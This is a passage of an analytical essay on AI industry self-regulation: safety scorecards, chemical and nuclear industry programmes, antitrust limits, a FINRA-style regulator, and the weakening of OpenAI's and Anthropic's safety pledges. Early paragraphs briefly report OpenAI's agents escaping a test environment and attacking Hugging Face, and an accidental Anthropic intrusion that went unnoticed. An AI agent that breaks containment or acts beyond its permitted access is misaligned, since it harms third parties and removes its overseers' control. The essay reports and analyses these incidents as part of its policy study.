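The easiest objection to both scorecards, which their makers raise themselves, is that a company's framework can be better or worse than its conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that accompanies a new model, although xAI's framework had committed the company to sharing test results. They also score whether a company has a process, not how good the process is. A company that sets its danger threshold so high that no model will cross it can still score well for having a threshold.

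The index is meant to reflect conduct, and it sometimes reveals decoupling. Its experts thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. But the institute relies mostly on public information and on what companies choose to tell it, and it can't verify their claims. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because the company ran a broad range of tests. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's first accidental intrusion happened in April, before the deadline, but the experts couldn't have marked the company down for it because Anthropic itself hadn't noticed it.

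The scorers are not fully independent. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, though the researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for. The rankings also depend on what the scorers count. Meta gets 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on SaferAI's criteria, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it includes safety research and other work outside a company's framework.

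Documents are still worth scoring. Employees and regulators can hold a company to its published framework, and comparing frameworks makes it harder for a company to call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. A framework can also affect daily work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework with stricter safeguards. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that training runs would have to meet the new requirements before staff could go on with their work (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI was responding to an accident, though, rather than to a competitor's better score.

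To measure a company's conduct, someone other than its own managers would have to collect the figures. Michigan asked infection-control staff from outside the intensive-care units to report the units' infection rates. England let each unit choose its own counting method, and some doctors then dismissed high rates as bad data, while others took doubtful low rates as proof that they had nothing to fix. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a new collaboration set out in 2011 to create a national surveillance system with a standard way of counting, and the surveillance programme began in April 2017. AI companies could track the number of escapes from test environments, or the share of test records that somebody reads, but at present each company would be collecting its own figures.

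## Industry safety programmes with and without penalties

An industry association could collect such figures from all its members, and some associations have gone further and tried to raise safety standards themselves. Companies that join an industry self-regulation programme of this kind promise to follow its code, and in return they can tell the public that they belong.

Free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any, can ruin such a club. Suppose five AI companies share a reputation because the public can't tell them apart. Each company that takes proper care spends 5 units on it, and the resulting trust brings each of the five 2 units of extra business. If all of them are careful, each gains 10, spends 5 and ends up with 5. If one quietly stops, it still gains 8 from the care of the other four and spends nothing, while the others drop to 3. Every company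 has the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, they all end up with nothing.

Castlegate gains 3 units by cheating, so a fine of more than 3 would stop it if the club always found out. If inspectors catch cheating only half the time, the fine has to be more than 6, and if nobody inspects, no fine is large enough.

A club can also suffer from adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract those with the most to hide. Suppose that Fernhill, a careful company, expects 2 units of trouble a year from protesters and lawsuits, and Castlegate, a careless one, expects 8. Outsiders assume that club members are careful, so membership halves a company's trouble, and the dues are 2. Fernhill would save only 1 by joining, so it stays out. Castlegate would save 4, so it joins. If the club inspected applicants and made Castlegate spend 5 on safety first, Castlegate would stay out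 too. Membership would then be a sign of real care, and Fernhill might find it worth the dues.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied programme without penalties is the chemical industry's Responsible Care, which began after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

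The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but no targets for emissions. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One board member described the programme's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

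King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories must report their toxic chemical releases. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The other companies served as the comparison group.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. If the normal amount was 50 units and a plant emitted 70, it was 20 units over. If it emitted 60 the next year, when the normal amount was 45, it was 15 units over and had improved relative to its peers. The researchers also measured the simple fall in each company's emissions.

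Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to join, as we would expect of companies with a reputation to lose. The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. But companies whose plants were dirtier than others in the same branch also joined more often. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, although a dirty company might also join because it has more to learn.

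After joining Responsible Care, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this second test had few changes in membership to compare. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. King and Lenox also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier.

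The comparison with non-members is important because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and anyone who looked only at members might have credited the programme for their cleaner plants. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

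### A second look at the chemical plants

If companies join a programme because they are having trouble cleaning up, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, the programme also covers its plant in Louisiana, although nothing has changed there. If the programme works, plants like the one in Louisiana should become cleaner.

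In a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution intensity (pollution relative to the number of workers) on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher for the size of the plant than it would have been outside the programme. The average plant was reducing this figure by about 6% a year, so the increase from joining offset roughly a year's reduction. In the final estimates, which used a larger set of plants, membership raised pollution intensity by about 15%.

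This method assumes that Dow learns nothing from cleaning up in New Jersey that it can use in Louisiana. That may be wrong, but the error would make members look cleaner than the programme had made them, so it can't explain why they look dirtier. The measure of size is weaker, because employee numbers are only a rough guide to how much a plant produces. A plant that automates will seem to pollute more for its size even if its emissions stay the same.

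The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents in their companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimates that membership cut accidents at plants by about two-thirds. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant and can kill its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Members may therefore have had selfish reasons to follow the programme's advice on accidents but little reason to follow its advice on emissions. An AI programme without penalties might similarly help companies stop thieves from copying their models but do less to prevent harm to outsiders.

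### How outside checks came in

The chemical association gradually became stricter with its members. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, it introduced optional outside reviews in 1994. Two years later it set a deadline for members to adopt all the codes and began reporting the slowest to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send the ranking to every member.

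By then only about half the members had had an outside review. A team of chemical managers and some outsiders checked, for example, whether a company had a plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. From 2002 the association moved to mandatory outside certification. Both pollution studies end before certification could have had much effect, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked.

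The distributors who store and deliver chemicals acted sooner and went further. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside firm, and nine more after 1998 for refusing on-site inspections. A company that failed an inspection had a year to correct the problems and pay for another.

Distributors accepted this because their business partners wanted it. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check the firms that handled their products, and distributors found a single strict inspection less trouble than a different one from every manufacturer. Nash reports that all 16 companies in an earlier study of Responsible Care, including those that had changed little in their own plants, had begun to audit their carriers. She concludes that such codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners,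 because a manufacturer loses little by dropping a bad distributor, while an association that expels a member loses that member's dues.

The equivalent in AI would be a bank or cloud-computing company that refused to buy from any model developer that hadn't undergone an outside safety inspection. But a customer with only two or three suppliers can't drop one as easily as Dow can drop a trucking firm. Nash also admits that nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' stricter code made them safer.

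### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry set up a programme with much stronger checks. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

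INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch people work, talk to them and read the records, and INPO then grades the plant. The grades aren't public, but INPO shows them at a yearly meeting of all the companies' chief executives, where an executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues whose businesses his plant is putting at risk.

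A poor grade also costs money. The operators insure each other's plants through a mutual company, which requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also made every operator liable for part of the damages from an accident at any reactor if they exceed the ordinary insurance. Each company therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected.

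The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO with its power to close plants. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the company's chairman and president both left within months. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of these cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

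Rees concludes that INPO made nuclear plants much safer. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's safety system detects a problem, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. These shutdowns are frequent enough to count, as hospital infections are, and each one strains the equipment.

But his case rests mainly on interviews, documents and the sequence of events, and he had no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at once, which makes its effect hard to identify. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with their reactors, so some of the improvement would have come without INPO. Inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had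 eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without catching it.

The industry was also unusually suited to such a club. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were regulated monopolies that served separate areas, so a company could teach another how to run a safer plant without losing customers to it.

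### Promises made to head off a law

The founders of both clubs hoped to keep the government from doing more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out the theory behind such efforts. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, since people have to organise and persuade legislators. In their theory, an industry can therefore avoid a law by improving just enough that the further improvement a law would bring isn't worth a campaign.

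A simplified version of their argument shows how much is enough. Suppose a law would force an industry to provide 10 units of care, each worth 1 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 4 and succeed with probability q. If the industry already provides s units voluntarily, the law would add only 10 − s. The public will not bother to campaign as long as:

q(10 − s) ≤ 4, or s ≥ 10 − 4 ÷ q

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary care needed to prevent it |
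|---|---|
| 100% | 6 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% or less | 0 |

Everybody can gain from such a bargain. When a campaign for a law is certain to succeed, the industry voluntarily provides 6 units of care instead of 10, and the public gets them without paying for the campaign. But voluntary care falls by more than half as the chance of a law drops from 80% to 50%, and at 40% the industry provides none.

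Maxwell and his colleagues also found that American emissions of toxic chemicals fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. That fits the theory, since a campaign is easier to mount where people have already organised. It also fits the simpler explanation that factory managers in those states share their neighbours' views.

The table treats the industry as one decision-maker, but each company decides for itself. If the law never passes, careless companies avoid it as well as careful ones, so each company has a reason to let the others provide the 6 units. The threat of a law therefore gives an industry a motive to start a club but does not make the members keep their promises.

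In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for their own violations, report them and correct them. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators often inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties, or if they had a poor record to begin with.

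Managers' reasons for volunteering may partly explain why inspections help and threats hurt. A plant manager who volunteers to look for violations probably wants to find them, and regular inspections show her staff that the work matters and that competitors can't skip it. A manager who volunteers because a regulator has just threatened her mainly wants the regulator to leave her alone. But plants weren't assigned to these groups at random, and a regulator may threaten the worst ones first. The researchers accounted for plants' past records, but perhaps not for everything a regulator knew.

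On this evidence the White House Accord began badly. The companies signed it after a summer of escapes, while the FTC was already investigating them, and no official will visit to check that they comply. The threat of a federal law, which led to the accord, could also fade, since Democrats can't pass one without Republican votes. If AI companies conclude that a federal law is unlikely, both the theory and the study of plants suggest that they will do less safety work, starting with the work that outsiders can't see. State laws and the EU's AI Act would still require some of that work.

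A company may keep a safeguard after the threat has gone if removing it would be expensive or embarrassing. If software blocks test machines from the internet by default, for instance, the block stays until someone decides to switch it off. A promise to have a person read the test records, however, lasts only if someone reads them every week.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing AI has to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists those four companies, Amazon and Meta as its members. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about risks, but it has published very little about how the agreement works.

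| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | about a tenth of chemical companies, but most of the output | every US operator of nuclear plants | most leading US developers, but not xAI |
| Inspection | self-assessment, with optional outside reviews from 1994 | visits by a team that includes other operators' staff | no public programme |
| Penalties | expulsion in theory | embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | none made public |
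| Shared liability | reputation only | mutual insurance and joint payments after a large accident | reputation only |
| Regulator that can stop the work | for breaches of environmental law | yes, the NRC | none in the US |

Thomas says the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, and noted in April 2026 that xAI was the only major American developer outside it. By the measures in the table, the Forum resembles the early Responsible Care programme much more than INPO, though it lacks a detailed common code like the one chemical companies had to sign.

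The Forum's membership is better than this suggests, because a handful of companies do most frontier AI development. With so few members, each can see that its own conduct affects the reputation of all. But the company that hasn't joined has one of the lowest scores on the AI Safety Index, and the Chinese developers haven't joined either. Responsible Care at least attracted polluting companies, which other members could then press to improve. The Forum's members can't do the same with the least careful developers if those developers never join.

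Information-sharing is the Forum's most promising activity, since a near miss at one company could often happen at another. But it evidently didn't prompt Anthropic to search its test records in July 2026, since that search began only after OpenAI's public disclosure. A club modelled on INPO would have sent engineers from other companies to check Anthropic's test machines before anything happened, and one of them might have asked whether the machines could reach the internet.

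AI companies would find such visits harder to accept than electricity companies did, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks reading Anthropic's test records would learn what Anthropic's next model can do. The Forum could instead hire permanent inspectors and forbid them to work for a member for some years afterwards. They would know less about current techniques than engineers who still build models, but they would be less likely to take one member's secrets to another.

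Shared liability could make members want inspections. Suppose five AI companies, including Castlegate and Fernhill, each have a 2% chance a year of causing $10 billion of damage, and they agree to split any bill equally. Castlegate's risk then costs Fernhill an average of $40 million a year (0.02 × $10 billion ÷ 5), which gives Fernhill a good reason to pay for inspectors at Castlegate. But Castlegate's own share of the damage it causes also falls, from an average of $200 million a year to $40 million, which makes it less careful unless it is inspected. Nuclear operators accepted shared liability and inspections together. AI companies that shared liability without inspections would probably be worse off than they are now.

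### When safety agreements look like a cartel

Competition law limits what a club of AI companies could do. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict how far companies can punish a competitor for breaking a joint agreement, which is partly why the chemical association had so little control over its members. An agreement to slow down AI development would carry even more legal risk.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits, but for most others they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes a coordinated pause, in which a company whose model fails a safety test tells its competitors, and all of them stop developing models of that kind until they know how to make them safe.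 This may be the most useful safety agreement that companies could make, but it is also an agreement between competitors to hold back a product, and courts treat limits on output as a classic restraint of trade.

A company that pauses alone runs no such risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. OpenAI's charter promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AI more capable than people at most valuable work, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead thinks stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision rather than an agreement. But assisting would need the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement to restrict output.

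Other forms of cooperation seem much safer legally, such as publishing tests, agreeing on technical standards or telling each other about accidents. Felstead thinks companies may avoid even these because they can't be sure they would survive in court, even if most would. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models that were already public. He suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would bring more scrutiny. They may also have wanted to keep their secrets.

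Antitrust law can be an obstacle to slowing down, but a company can also use it as an excuse not to. A company that wants to slow down can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and say whether it would object. Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidance, but a request would at least show that the company was serious.

He proposes several other remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow a pause after a specific danger sign, for a limited time and subject to review.
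- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a section on AI safety.

Guidelines would be the quickest option because they don't need Congress. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the previous guidelines. But guidelines only explain how the two agencies interpret the law, so a customer or smaller competitor could still sue and claim three times its losses. Encouragement from the White House doesn't guarantee protection either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price, although they argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The Accord's signatories are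 probably safe from antitrust claims when they agree on minimum internal controls, since these don't directly restrict what anyone can sell. They would face much more legal risk if they agreed to delay their next models.

Any exemption should be narrow, because companies could use a broad one against their competitors. Suppose Fernhill and Castlegate are the two largest AI companies and a cheaper competitor is catching up. If the law let them impose a safety pause on the whole industry whenever they liked, they could use it to protect their lead. A rule that allows a pause only after a failed test, confirmed by an outside body, would be harder to abuse.

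### A self-regulator with legal powers

Thomas wants Congress to solve the free-riding and antitrust problems together by giving the industry's club the force of law. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation whose $1.3 billion budget comes from the firms' fees. But a firm can't trade securities for customers without joining, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve FINRA's rules. FINRA can inspect its members, fine them and ban them from the business permanently. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

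Thomas's proposal would require every AI company above a certain size to join a similar body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. A new federal agency would supervise the body. The body could update a test immediately, though the agency could suspend the change. Larger changes would need the agency's approval within months. If a new model crossed a danger threshold for biological weapons, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that skipped them could face a fine or have to withdraw the model, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

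This would fix what was wrong with Responsible Care. Castlegate could not stay outside or ignore the code without consequences, and Fernhill would not lose customers to a competitor that skipped the tests. Because the rules would be based in statute, the companies could agree on them without breaking antitrust law. The body could also pay inspectors more than the government can. King and Lenox concluded from the chemical and nuclear programmes that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and a well-paid inspectorate backed by an agency would come close to meeting that need.

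The obvious danger is that the companies would control their own regulator. FINRA has thousands of members, but an AI body might have a dozen, all rich and each with a board seat. Thomas would balance them with independent directors approved by the agency, and he argues that a dozen companies are easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid. But an agency that relies on companies' staff to write its technical rules may struggle to notice when a rule is too weak. INPO had a similar problem, which the NRC partly addressed by sending its own inspectors to the plants.

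Thomas also says that large companies could hardly use the rules to keep out newcomers, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add little to that. This argument holds only while the membership threshold is high enough to exempt small developers. A developer in China would be outside the body's reach unless it wanted to sell its models in the United States.

Like most of the alternatives, the proposal needs an act of Congress. Thomas thinks it could pass because companies would get one national rulebook and a part in writing it, while safety advocates would get enforceable rules. President Trump, who likes self-policing, might also find it easier to sign than a law that put government inspectors in charge. But in negotiations, the companies would have strong reasons to accept the club and resist the agency that is supposed to supervise it.

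## Whether a company's safety promises hold when they become costly

Until Congress creates such an agency, the companies' own promises have to substitute for much of its oversight. A promise is binding when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. It can therefore stop being binding when circumstances change, even if the wording stays the same.

Suppose a company called Fernhill promises in 2023 not to release a dangerous model until it has secured its computers against thieves. Breaking the promise would lose it recruits and customers and embarrass it, a total loss of 50 units. The security work delays its next model by two weeks, a loss of only 10, so Fernhill keeps its word. Three years later, foreign governments want to steal its models, and adequate security would take eighteen months, a loss of 400. Breaking the promise would still lose it only 50. Fernhill's good conduct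 in the early years told outsiders very little about what it would do now.

A company can also escape a promise without openly breaking it, by rewriting it or by deciding that the danger it was meant to address hasn't arrived yet. If rewriting the promise costs Fernhill 20 units, the promise no longer constrains the company once keeping it costs more than 20, however bad the scandal over an open breach would be.

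California's SB 53 makes it only slightly more expensive for a developer to violate its own safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A company can also still rewrite its framework.

Many safety promises were never meant to bind. Some only state an intent. The AI companies said they "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, so a company can miss that date without breaking its word. Other promises are conditional and take effect only if rivals do something first. For example, Castlegate might promise to check its test machines once Fernhill has checked its own. Such a promise can bind Castlegate, but only if Castlegate can find out whether Fernhill has done so.

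### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

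In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 items taken word for word from the commitments. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise by the end of 2024. Press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

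The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with about 41% for the other ten. The Forum may have helped its members, but the commitments also suited them better, because some of the other signers mostly use models that others trained.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
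|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Reports what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| Tests for all the dangers listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
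| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also help sell their products. Every company reports what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Rewarding outsiders who report faults had the next lowest, 34%. Marking AI-generated pictures and sound had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies got these points automatically because they had no models that produce either. The other eight averaged 84%.

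A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret from thieves. But the need for secrecy can't explain all the missing security evidence, because at least one company published evidence for each of the three security items.

The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

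None of the 30 items required a company to delay or cancel a product, yet companies showed evidence of meeting only about half of them. It would be optimistic to expect companies to do better on promises that do require a delay or cancellation.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

A promise to hold back a dangerous model can cost far more than anything the companies promised the White House. When OpenAI issued the April 2025 version of its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

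OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and OpenAI's decision to make tests for political disinformation voluntary.

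The argument for the clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use another company's model. Suppose Fernhill's model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and Castlegate releases an equally capable one that refuses 40%. Anyone planning an attack will use Castlegate's. Fernhill could then lower its refusal rate to 50% and meet all four conditions, because it would add little to the overall risk and still be stricter than Castlegate.

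However, if Castlegate later improves and refuses 90% of dangerous requests, criminals will prefer Fernhill's model unless Fernhill restores its old safeguards. Castlegate's managers can then point to Fernhill whenever somebody proposes raising that to 95%. Each company can truthfully claim that its own lapse makes little difference as long as the other's continues.

The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful of the four because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has announced one. OpenAI itself judges how the adjustment affects overall risk, and it does so while losing customers to a competitor.

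### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety promises were stronger. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. According to PC Gamer, the original policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety work.

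Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception, which was widened in 2024. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed this in a much more ordinary situation, when a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

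Anthropic also narrowed a security requirement in May 2025, the same month that it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees who might steal it. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the requirement easier to meet just as it took effect.

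On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and still promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its plans for better safeguards are now statements of intent, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. It will delay a model only under conditions that depend on its competitors:

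| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | yes, while it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs | safeguards at least as good as theirs | yes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | a significant effort to match it | not necessarily |

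"Highly capable" covers only models that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI or weapons development. The table also leaves out the situation that worries people most, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic no longer promises to delay anything in such a race. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

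Williams and Freund point out that the old exception already made the promise conditional. The new policy changed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic would start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point matters because companies often can't tell how careful their rivals are. Suppose that over ten months, Fernhill is sure for one month that all its rivals are careful, sure for three that at least one is not, and unsure for the other six. It would keep strong safeguards for seven months under the old rule, but for only one under the new rule. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

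The condition about competitors is also hard to meet because every one of them must show that its safeguards are strong. If each of four competitors independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is only 41% (0.8⁴).

### The case for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change, the first being that its danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

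It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In a TIME interview quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

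Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, thinks the old promise also distorted Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, so everyone who assessed a model had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure.

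Karnofsky also argues that people work harder towards a difficult goal they can reach than towards an impossible one. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build filters against weapons requests, which required help from many departments with other priorities. The policy's higher levels offered no such reachable target, so staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement never applied. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, which he helped METR develop in 2023. He thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity.

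Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft of the new policy. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. This supports Anthropic's account of its difficulties, but if a company can't tell how dangerous its models are, that is also a reason to build them more slowly.

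### The critics' reading

Critics mostly object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. Williams and Freund write that many took it as binding despite the exception, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people may have joined or defended the company because of that belief. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he now calls a mistake. Karnofsky's account of what he meant by such policies in 2023 therefore doesn't settle what the company meant, or what its recruiters told people.

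Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's removal of the promise but later accepted it. They see little value in a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. If Anthropic had left the promise in writing and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down how much its own models added to the danger. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

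They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Axios counted four leading companies that have weakened their promises to pause, but the four may include Anthropic, so the count doesn't show how many followed Anthropic. The critics' sharpest argument was that if Anthropic is right that no company can realistically stop alone, it should push much harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei has since moved in that direction by proposing a federal law in November.

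### Whether a promise to pause alone was ever sensible

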